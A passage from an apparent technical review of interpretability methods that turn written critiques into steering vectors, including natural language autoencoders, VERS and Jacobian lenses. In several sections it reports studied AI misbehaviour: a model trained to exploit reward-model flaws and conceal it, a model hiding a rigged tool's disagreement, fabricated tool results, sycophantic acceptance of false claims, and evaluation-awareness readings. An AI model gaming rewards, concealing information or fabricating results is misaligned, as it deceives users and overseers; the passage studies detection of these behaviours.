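N is the number of steps, usually three, and T sets the overall strength. With T = 2 and N = 2, each step adds v. An activation at (0, 0) might move by (1, 0) and then, from its new position, by (0.5, 1), ending at (1.5, 1). If v were the same everywhere, FLAS would be ordinary steering with strength T.

FLAS uses HyperSteer's training loss plus a penalty when different concepts move activations in similar directions. Without the penalty, the score on new concepts in Gemma-2-2B fell from 1.015 to 0.932. Because of the penalty, well-separated directions in FLAS aren't evidence that the language model itself separates the concepts.

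In the 2B model, FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts and prompting scored 0.762. In the 9B model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. The lead in the 2B model is large, but the 0.022 lead in the 9B model is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.04 that Jin and colleagues estimated for their 100 test concepts in the 2B model. They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which used a different set of concepts. FLAS needed between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outscore prompting in the 2B model.

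The paths curve. In a ten-step version, the first steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the later ones, while the later steps had similarities above 0.7 with each other. The paths for all concepts started in a shared direction and then separated. The total movement also differed between tokens, with an average similarity of only 0.294. Jin and colleagues suggest that earlier assumptions about the geometry of activations may be incomplete. But the paths are weak evidence about how the model represents a concept, because they show how a network learned to produce an effect. A one-step version still scored 0.837.

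FLAS has no single vector to compare with a difference of means, so someone starting from a critique would have to make the comparison token by token.

### Learning the model's own activations

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, made a comparison of this kind. Their network also turns text into a flow, but it learns to reproduce activations instead of outputs. In training, they record an activation a₁ while the model reads a text with a known label, such as "Be evil", and mix it with random noise a₀:

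a_t = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁

The network takes the mixture and the label as input and learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the real activation. Steering moves an activation partway back to noise under one description, then rebuilds it under another.

They then measured the cosine similarity between these edits and a difference-of-means vector for the requirement that an answer start with certain words. The similarity was higher at the start of the answer than in the middle or at the end, as it should be if the edits match the concept. This result covers one formatting rule, so it doesn't show that edits for a behaviour such as giving in would match.

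UniSteer can also classify an activation. It partly turns the activation into noise, rebuilds it under each candidate description, and picks the description that gives the smallest error. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, this was 85% accurate with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72% for a difference of means. A researcher could in principle give it the activations of a criticised answer and check whether "gives in to a false claim" or "agrees with a true claim" fits better. Shi and colleagues only tested labels of a kind that was in the training data, so the method might not work on a new complaint. A related approach, the activation reconstructor, rebuilds an activation from a written account of it.

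### When a prompt works as well

In AxBench's prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction for each concept, which goes before the user's question. This also needs no examples or access to the model's activations. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran the methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, training HyperSteer and FLAS on only 500 concepts. Prompting beat both networks in both Gemma models. A developer who just wants a model to stop giving in should probably try a prompt first.

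Sun and colleagues point out that models can forget instructions and that users can get around them, but they don't test whether HyperSteer is more reliable in these cases. Researchers can continuously adjust the strength of steering, but it takes extra computation. In the 2B model, HyperSteer slows prompt processing by a factor of about 3.5, and FLAS slows the generation of each token by a factor of about 1.5.

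A worse answer can also get a higher AxBench score. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks why stars are hard to see from a city, and the requested concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The prompted model explained light pollution without using numbers and scored 0. FLAS scored 1.2 for an answer that cited a US government agency as saying that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky. The figure appears to be invented, and AxBench doesn't check facts. Invented facts would be a serious side effect if the complaint were about accepting false claims.

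The stronger reason to generate a vector is to examine an answer the model has already given. A researcher can project the activations from the criticised answer onto the vector, whereas a prompt can only change the next answer. HyperSteer could generate candidate vectors for thousands of complaints with little compute, but a high projection would be hard to interpret until someone compares those vectors with the model's own representations.

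## Editing a written account of an activation

A network such as HyperSteer learns to produce vectors that affect the target model, but its training doesn't compare them with the model's own activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from those activations. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A researcher can then change a phrase in the description and rebuild the activation again. The difference between the two rebuilt activations is a vector produced by a change of wording, which is also what a critic supplies.

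### From activation to text and back

Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent a placeholder token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

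A fresh copy of the model can't do either job. As a verbaliser, it writes nonsense because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trains both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the last token. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

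Joint training drops the summaries. The verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns it into AR(z), and training reduces the squared error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. A penalty applies when the verbaliser drifts from the way it wrote after its warm start, which helps keep the text readable.

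The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.18, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Real NLAs reach about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

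Editing the text is useful only if the reconstructor relies on its ordinary meaning, not on a private code shared by the two parts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

### From an edit to a vector

To make a vector, the researcher has the verbaliser describe an activation h, edits the description, and passes both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, rescaled to suit the length of h, goes back into the model:

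Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5. The reconstructor turns the original text into (2.5, 3.5) and the edited text into (2.5, 1.5). The difference is (0, −2), which becomes (0, −1) when scaled to length 1. With α = 0.4, the step has length 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the model continues from (3, 4) + 2 × (0, −1) = (3, 2). The reconstructor was off by 0.5 in both numbers, but the subtraction removes this error because it is the same for both texts, though real errors won't cancel this neatly.

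The first test used rhyme, because earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line ending in "grab it", which the model normally follows with a line about a starving rabbit. The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting vector at that one token. When the vector was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

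Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same kind of replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which the earlier work located the planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 may therefore have come from the layer as much as from the text, though the team also suggests that the plan could be spread over several tokens.

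The rhyme is weak evidence because the edited text contains the word "mouse" many times, so the vector may just make the model more likely to write it. The second test avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention it, and the team edited them to change the reward for even numbers to a penalty. They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions of the same token and added it at that token. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

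Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose its number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may simply respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The difference matters much more for explaining the model's original answer than for changing its behaviour. Small changes to the prompt also alter how often the model picks an even number, and the team couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

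### VERS: 35 edits, one direction

Both of those vectors were applied to the same token they were made at, but a concept vector has to work in conversations it didn't come from. In *VERS*, Vitenko (November 2026) tested this with a familiar fault in reasoning models. These models write out their working before they answer, and they often interrupt it with "Wait" to check a result that is already right.

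Vitenko trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and built the vector from a single solution to a competition problem.

1. Find the paragraph breaks where the next paragraph starts with a word of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". The chosen solution has 35.
2. Have the verbaliser describe the activation at each break. The last paragraph of a description predicts the text to come.
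3. Keep the other paragraphs and replace the last one with a fixed passage, which predicts that the solution will carry on with a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."
4. Rebuild both versions, subtract, scale each difference to length 1, average all 35, and scale the average to length 1.

The result is a direction N. While the model solves other problems, Vitenko adds N, scaled to the same length as the activation, at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. This stage doesn't use the verbaliser or the reconstructor.

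The descriptions reflect the coming doubt. Across 289 solutions, 43.6% of the descriptions made just before a "Wait" contained that word, compared with 1.7% of those made before an ordinary paragraph. Single edits also had roughly the intended effect. At breaks before "Wait", the model started its next paragraph with doubt 96.5% of the time. One "continue" edit at a quarter of the usual strength lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%.

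The main comparison is with a difference of means, computed from activations before "Wait" paragraphs and before ordinary paragraphs in 297 solutions. Each cell below gives the share of tokens saved, then the change in accuracy in percentage points. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and MATH-500 of harder ones.

| Questions | VERS | Difference of means | Prompt asking for concision | Random directions |
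|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 | 45.8%, −0.82 | – | 34.9%, −0.09 | – |
| GSM8K, 997 easy ones | 42.9%, −0.78 | 26.8%, −0.30 | 37.0%, −0.55 | −18.9 to 0%, −0.2 to +0.1 |
| MATH-500 | 31.3%, −3.05 | 20.1%, −1.45 | 23.9%, −1.75 | −7.6 to −5.2%, 0 to +0.35 |
| 128 competition problems | 14.1%, −7.0 | 9.3%, −5.7 | – | – |

Random directions never shortened the answers on average, so N does more than disturb the model. It is harder to say whether N is better than the difference of means. N saves more tokens but loses more accuracy everywhere, and Vitenko tuned the two directions separately, which left N at twice the strength of the other. On a different set of 400 MATH questions, N at half strength still saved 29.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.62 points, which suggests that much of the accuracy loss at full strength was avoidable there. It wasn't avoidable on the competition problems,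 where accuracy still fell by 5.6 points at half strength.

In another test, Vitenko steered with both directions at the same strength on 150 questions. Both removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, but N shortened the median working by 55%, while the difference of means shortened it by 27%. The edit had apparently changed more than the habit of writing "Wait". Prompting for concision is a strong alternative to steering on easy questions and the better choice on some harder ones. On the 322 GSM8K questions outside the easy set, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it roughly unchanged.

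A vector for a critique should also be able to detect the fault. Vitenko has some evidence on this from larger models in the same family, whose activations he mapped into the small model's space. At nearly a thousand paragraph breaks, a larger model and the small one were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. That difference correlated with the difference between their projections onto N, at 0.38 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.17 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both correlations are modest, but the first is higher than any Vitenko got by comparing the written descriptions (0.19 at most).

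### Useful and useless doubt

The complaint behind VERS is about useless checks, but N doesn't separate those from checks that catch mistakes. On MATH-500, steering didn't change accuracy on the easiest problems but lowered it by 8.2 points on the hardest, where checks are more likely to be needed. Vitenko cautions that steering could also have hurt accuracy in some other way.

To look for a more selective direction, he forced the model to give its current answer before and after each of 43,539 bouts of doubt. In 1.8% of them a wrong answer became right, and in 41.4% a right answer stayed right. He then built one direction from the useless bouts and another from the useful ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same difficulty in early layers, where sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same vector.

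The activations contain some information about whether a bout of doubt will be useful. A probe that read them just before the doubt began could tell useful from useless bouts with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Vitenko used a similar probe to decide where not to steer, accuracy was no higher than when he skipped breaks at random, and the answers were longer. A critic who says "you check too much" has named a property that the model may represent as a single thing, but removing it would be a mistake because some of the checking is useful.

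### The edit that should have added doubt

Vitenko also tried the opposite edit. In the same 35 descriptions, he replaced the last paragraph with one predicting "Wait, let me double-check that." and used the edited descriptions to build a second direction, P. Steering along P should have produced more doubt, but at three strengths it changed the number of doubting paragraphs per answer by −1.1 to +1.3 from a base of about 27 to 29, which is within the margin of error. Steering along −N, the reverse of the first direction, raised the count from 28.7 to 53.2 at a quarter of full strength.

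P and N are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.022, so P isn't the reverse of N. A toy example shows how this can happen. The first number of an activation stands for doubt and the second for some detail of phrasing. A description written just before a "Wait" contains doubt, and the activation rebuilt from it is (2, 1). The "continue" edit removes the doubt and gives (0, 1), a difference of (−2, 0). The doubt is already in the description, so the "doubt" edit changes only the phrasing and gives (2, 0), a difference of (0, −1).

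Vitenko hasn't tested the explanation he suggests here, but another of his results fits it. At ordinary paragraph breaks, where there was no doubt beforehand, a single edit adding doubt raised the share of doubting continuations from 8.8% to 35.1%. Where a researcher makes an edit seems to matter as much as its content, because an edit can only remove a fault that the activation has or add one that it lacks.

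### Is the verbaliser needed at all?

VERS inserts the same replacement passage at all 35 breaks. The paragraphs before it are the same in both versions, so much of their effect may cancel in the subtraction. The remaining difference is mainly between a standard sentence about continuing and whatever the verbaliser had predicted. Vitenko might have got a similar direction by writing both texts by hand, one about checking and one about continuing, and giving them to the reconstructor. He didn't test this, and he lists it first among the experiments still to do.

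The choice of wording affected his direction more than the choice of activations did. When he built the direction from other solutions or other paragraph breaks, the new versions had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another. When he paraphrased the replacement passage five times, the average similarity between the directions was only 0.754. This makes it more important to know whether hand-written text would work equally well. If it did, the method would be closer to HyperSteer than it looks, since it would turn a sentence into a vector without examining any particular answer.

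The NLA was also working on unfamiliar material. Its FVE was 0.632 on new web and chat text but only 0.304 on the written working of reasoning models, so its descriptions missed most of the variation in the activations that VERS edits. The descriptions also contained invented details. At one break, where the model had just found a contradiction, the verbaliser correctly reported the contradiction but supported this with a quoted sentence that appears nowhere in the solution.

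### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain inventions of this kind, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims in the descriptions about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated across the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

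In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem in an NLA for Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but somewhat less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had planted in the activations. Using the same rewards and penalties from the start of training made the descriptions vague, because vague claims are seldom false.

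An invented quotation in a paragraph that the edit leaves unchanged appears in both versions, so its effect should mostly cancel. An invention in the sentence being edited is worse, because the researcher would be removing something that the activation never contained. All of these checks also concern the text the model read, which anyone can look up, but there is no such record for checking claims about what the model was doing.

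Independent methods can sometimes fill the gap. In one of the Anthropic cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the right answer, without mentioning that the tool disagreed. A user who saw the tool's output could reasonably object that the model had hidden it. The descriptions suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had worked out beforehand. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the team took as a sign that it had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive. The team then traced which SAE features had contributed to the answer and found that the model had computed a number ending in 91 before it called the tool. This confirmed where the answer came from, but it couldn't confirm the team's interpretation of the mentions of deception.

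### Identifying an activation or explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the training criterion itself. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. In the running example, a description might read, "The user has proposed 5 as the answer to 18 − 12, and the assistant is giving in to please them." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, but the second half is the part a critic cares about. If the second half instead blamed an arithmetic slip, the description would be false, but it would score just as well as long as the rebuilt activation was equally close to the original.

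The argument was published in October 2026 without new experiments, but some existing results support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that true claims mattered more for reconstruction than false ones, and that false claims on a related subject mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score for closeness would produce the same ranking. Bazzani and Mossing found that some useful abilities declined with longer training while reconstruction kept improving. For instance, their NLA became worse at naming a plausible technique behind the model's answer to a maths problem.

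The objection has less force against the edits, because the evidence for them is how the model behaves after the change. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word "penalised" moved the activation and that the behaviour followed. In their view, the verification came from the steering, and the reconstruction score contributed nothing. That seems right, and it means every edit made from a critique would need its own steering test, however convincing the description sounds.

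### Does the text report what is there?

If a description leaves out the fault, the model may not have represented it, or the verbaliser may have missed it. Bazzani and Mossing measured how often the verbaliser misses things by adding vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checking whether the descriptions mentioned them. Although they had trained the NLA on layer 24, it reported the added concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that reads 28 layers at once was more sensitive to these concepts than the original.

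The choice of layer also mattered in Anthropic's work. The team studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An NLA near the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned these flaws. Descriptions from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them, so a researcher who read only that layer would have missed the cause.

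Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA can distinguish a model that was misled from one that was simply wrong, which is close to the complaint in the running example. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, the mark had made no difference. A judge then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark and estimated which case it was. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study in which NLAs were no better than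 the bare transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. So the descriptions are a poor substitute for replaying the conversation without the user's false claim.

The results on fabrication are more encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the made-up passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without a fabrication, about 1% of descriptions falsely indicated one. The detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare versions of the method. The verbaliser could also be detecting the broken tool rather than any awareness of making things up.

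### Do the descriptions add and subtract?

Editing relies on the assumption that differences between activations have a meaning of their own. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested this with word analogies in October 2026, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. In the classic analogy, a researcher subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds "woman", and hopes the result is close to "queen". The team did the same arithmetic on activations from four open models, using about 30,000 analogies on subjects such as capitals, currencies and verb tenses, and then asked the verbaliser to describe the result.

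When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the target word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbaliser might have named the target by association, since "woman" alone could suggest "queen". The team therefore looked only at analogies where the description of the third word by itself never mentioned the target. In these, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still named the target. The results were weaker in three of the four models when the activations came from tokens after the word.

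This is good evidence that the verbaliser can read vectors that no single piece of text produced. It bears on edits only indirectly, because the analogies test the verbaliser, while an edit subtracts two outputs of the reconstructor. The analogies also involve capitals and verb tenses, which are much simpler than giving in to a user. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried something closer to behaviour by describing the difference between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. Their method revealed the secret word that most of the copies had learned to hide. On models with emergent misalignment, it did better than a method that only reads the model's output, but worse than the best existing tools for comparing models.

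### Using the critique as the edit

In both Anthropic's experiments and VERS, the researchers chose the fault and wrote the edit themselves instead of starting from a critique. The following procedure for the running example is therefore a proposal.

1. Take the activation at the token just before the model accepts the 5, and have the verbaliser describe it several times. Look for a passage that recurs and concerns the fault, such as a prediction that the assistant will confirm the user's result.
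2. Rewrite only that passage, so that it predicts a correction of the user's result. Leave the rest alone, including any invented details.
3. Rebuild both versions, subtract, and average over many conversations in which the model gave in to a false claim.
4. Add the vector in new conversations, some where the user is wrong and some where the user is right.

As with HyperSteer, the critique's own words would probably work badly. The reconstructor was trained on passages that describe a text and predict what comes next, so someone has to rewrite the critique as a prediction about the answer.

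The failure of the doubt edit suggests that the direction of an edit matters. A criticised answer already has the fault, so the edit should remove it, as the "continue" edit did. A researcher who wants a vector that adds the fault, for example to check that it brings the behaviour back, will probably do better to reverse the first vector than to write the opposite edit at the same tokens.

Changing "confirm" to "correct" would also reduce ordinary agreement. The double subtraction suggested for persona vectors could help. The researcher would make a matching edit in conversations where the user is right, changing "confirm" to "contradict", and subtract the resulting vector from the first before any rescaling. The remaining vector should represent giving in, provided that the two edits affect the reconstructor's output in the same way.

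The verbaliser may never mention the fault, in which case the researcher would have to add a sentence about it. The edit would then depend on hand-written text, which Vitenko did not test. A researcher could easily test this here, because Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several open models. They could write two short descriptions, one of an assistant accepting a false sum and one of an assistant correcting it, pass both through the reconstructor, and compare the difference between the outputs with the vector from the edited descriptions. If the two vectors steered equally well, the description of the criticised answer would have added nothing, and researchers could pass the critique straight to the reconstructor.

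## Finding the layer, token and component where the concept matters

The methods so far turn words into a vector, but the same vector may matter at one layer and token and have no effect at another. Most of these methods choose the location by a simple rule. HyperSteer adds its vector at layer 20, and the persona procedure keeps whichever layer steers best. But to explain a criticised answer, a researcher needs to know where the concept affected that answer.

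### Pulling words back through the network

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, start from the output. They choose words that express a concept, then work out which small changes to an earlier activation would make those words more likely. Their calculation uses these symbols:

- h is the activation at one layer and token, and v is the direction in which the researcher pushes it.
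- z is the list of scores, called logits, that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.
- p is the list of probabilities that the softmax function makes from those scores.
- r has one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
- J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each score rises with each number in h.

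The expression of the concept is r · p, the total probability of its words. A small push v changes the scores by Δz ≈ Jv. Since probabilities must sum to 1, a token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average:

Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − m), where m = Σ_j p_j Δz_j

Adding this up over the concept's words gives the first-order change in expression:

Δ(r · p) ≈ Σ_i r_i p_i (Δz_i − m) = rᵀFJv, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

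The vector g = JᵀFr is the concept "pulled back" to the activation, and g · v predicts the effect of pushing the activation along v. One backward pass through the model computes g for every layer and token.

Suppose a user has claimed that 18 − 12 is 5. In this example, the next token can only be "5", "6" or "Hmm", the activation has two numbers, and the concept's only word is "5".

| Next token | r | p | Score change per unit of h₁ | Score change per unit of h₂ |
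|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| "6" | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| "Hmm" | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Raising h₁ by 1 raises the average score by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability of "5" therefore rises by about 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15, close to the exact 0.146. The same calculation for h₂ gives −0.09, so g is (0.15, −0.09).

### Three conditions for an effect

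The sum in the formula is the covariance between r and Jv, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

Δ(r · p) ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The first factor, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is highest when the concept's words have a total probability of 0.5 and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's words, on a scale from −1 to 1. For h₁ in the example, the product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. If "5" had started with a probability of 0.01, responsiveness would have been only about 0.1. Pushing h₂ has an alignment of about −0.65, so it makes "5" less likely.

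They tested the three factors on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini wrote completions with and without each concept, and they used the tokens that appeared only in the completions with the concept as its words. Few directions had much capacity, with a median effective number of 23 to 47 per activation, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available dimensions. While the text stayed fluent, steering mostly moved probability between words that were already likely, and 94.5% of the increase went to the top 2.5% of tokens. Alignment varied a lot with the context. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

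In the main experiment, Shafran and Geva added difference-of-means vectors while the models read 16,000 passages of web text. They compared trials in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept.

One example shows how much the choice of token matters. The prompt states that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. The final token has the highest capacity, but the vector for "green" has an alignment of 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing along the vector at that earlier word raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as pushing at the final token, even though the earlier word is seven tokens further from the answer.

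The results also explain why probes that detect a concept well often steer badly. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to 128 directions with high capacity, median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes often did no better than a difference of means, which already has more capacity than an ordinary probe.

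For the complaint in the running example, choosing the words is difficult because "yes" and "you're right" also appear when the user is correct. A researcher could use the specific wrong answer, "5", and compute g · v for the sycophancy vector at every layer and token of the conversation. High values would mark the places where a push towards sycophancy would do most to make the model answer "5", but they wouldn't show that the model had moved in that direction by itself.

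### Averaging over contexts

The pullback describes one context. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages over many, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The team's reason is that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with the use of that word in the prompt. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

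over a thousand prompts, all tokens t and all tokens t′ from t onwards. Here h_final is the activation at the last layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and let the model's usual final step turn the result into a ranking of words. Roughly speaking, the top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words the lens shows can reveal assessments that the model doesn't write down, such as that a piece of code contains a bug. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and ablating those representations could produce bad behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The middle layers are the most useful to search, because the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and switch to the next word of the output in the last few. The tokens of the message itself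 can also be searched, because a chat model's reactions can appear in the lens while it is still processing the message. For example, a reaction to the claim that 18 − 12 is 5 might be visible before the answer begins.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that outside researchers replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also notes that the team concedes well-practised misbehaviour may bypass these representations. That could be a serious problem for complaints that a model agrees too readily, since agreeing with users is probably among the things a chat model has practised most. The basic lens also covers only single tokens, and most critiques take more than one word to express.

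### Ranking a phrase against its rivals

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the lens to phrases. Their method, Concept Lens, has four steps.

1. Take the top words from the lens and let the model complete them into candidate phrases, such as "black hole" from "black".
2. Put each phrase C into a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep it in mind and then states that Paris is the capital of France.
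3. Record the activations h_t on the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual activation μ_t at each token, and take a weighted average: v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t − μ_t).
4. Compare v_C with the activation under study by their estimated effects on the final layer, and rank the phrases together with single words.

If the activation and v_C come from different layers, the team first uses the averaged Jacobian to find the vector at the activation's layer whose estimated effect is closest to that of v_C.

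The test used 2,400 prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. In one, the model has to infer "black hole" from a description before it can answer "event horizon". Averaged across five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts. With R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers, this rose to 54.5%. A version of the lens with a fixed list of phrases reached 21.7%.

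Most failures happened because the right phrase wasn't among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. That result is more relevant to a critique, because the critic supplies the phrase.

A phrase could rank high because it suits the topic, regardless of what the activation contains. To check this, the team kept the phrases and their vectors fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a paired prompt. The ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept. In another test, they removed one concept's direction from the activation and added its partner's. The partner's answer then entered the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. Removing the original direction without adding the partner's pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more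 than half of trials, but the partner's answer rarely replaced it.

One of their examples resembles the running complaint. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and to a contradictory one. For the contradictory puzzle, the highest-ranked phrase was "contradiction between the statements", though the answer didn't mention one. This is a single case, but it suggests a test for sycophancy. A researcher could rank "the user is mistaken" against "the user is correct" just before the model accepts the 5. If the first phrase ranked much higher, the model had probably represented the error and agreed anyway. "Sycophancy" would be a worse phrase to test because its vector might represent the topic instead of the behaviour, as with Lindsey's word vectors.

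### Asking a question and following the gradient

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024, before natural language autoencoders. It replaces the list of words or phrases with a question. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a language model writes prompts that give the target model some property, such as a persona or a goal, along with questions and answers about that property. A second model, the verbaliser, learns to answer the questions from the target's activations.

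Researchers can then run the process in reverse. They write the answer they want, such as "yes" to "Will the assistant correct the user's mistake?", and change the activation to make the verbaliser more likely to give it:

h′ = h + η ∇_h log q(answer | question, h)

Here q is the verbaliser's probability for the answer and η sets the step size. The gradient has a separate value for each token the verbaliser reads, so its length at each token indicates where a small change would alter the answer most.

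This method suits a critique because it needs only a question and an answer. But the gradient passes through the verbaliser, so a change that alters the verbaliser's answer may not change the target model's behaviour. The verbaliser may also give wrong answers to questions unlike those it trained on. *Activation Oracles* (2025) points out that earlier LatentQA work covered only narrow subjects, such as the model's beliefs about a user, and addresses this by training on more varied tasks.

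### Letting attention choose the token and layer

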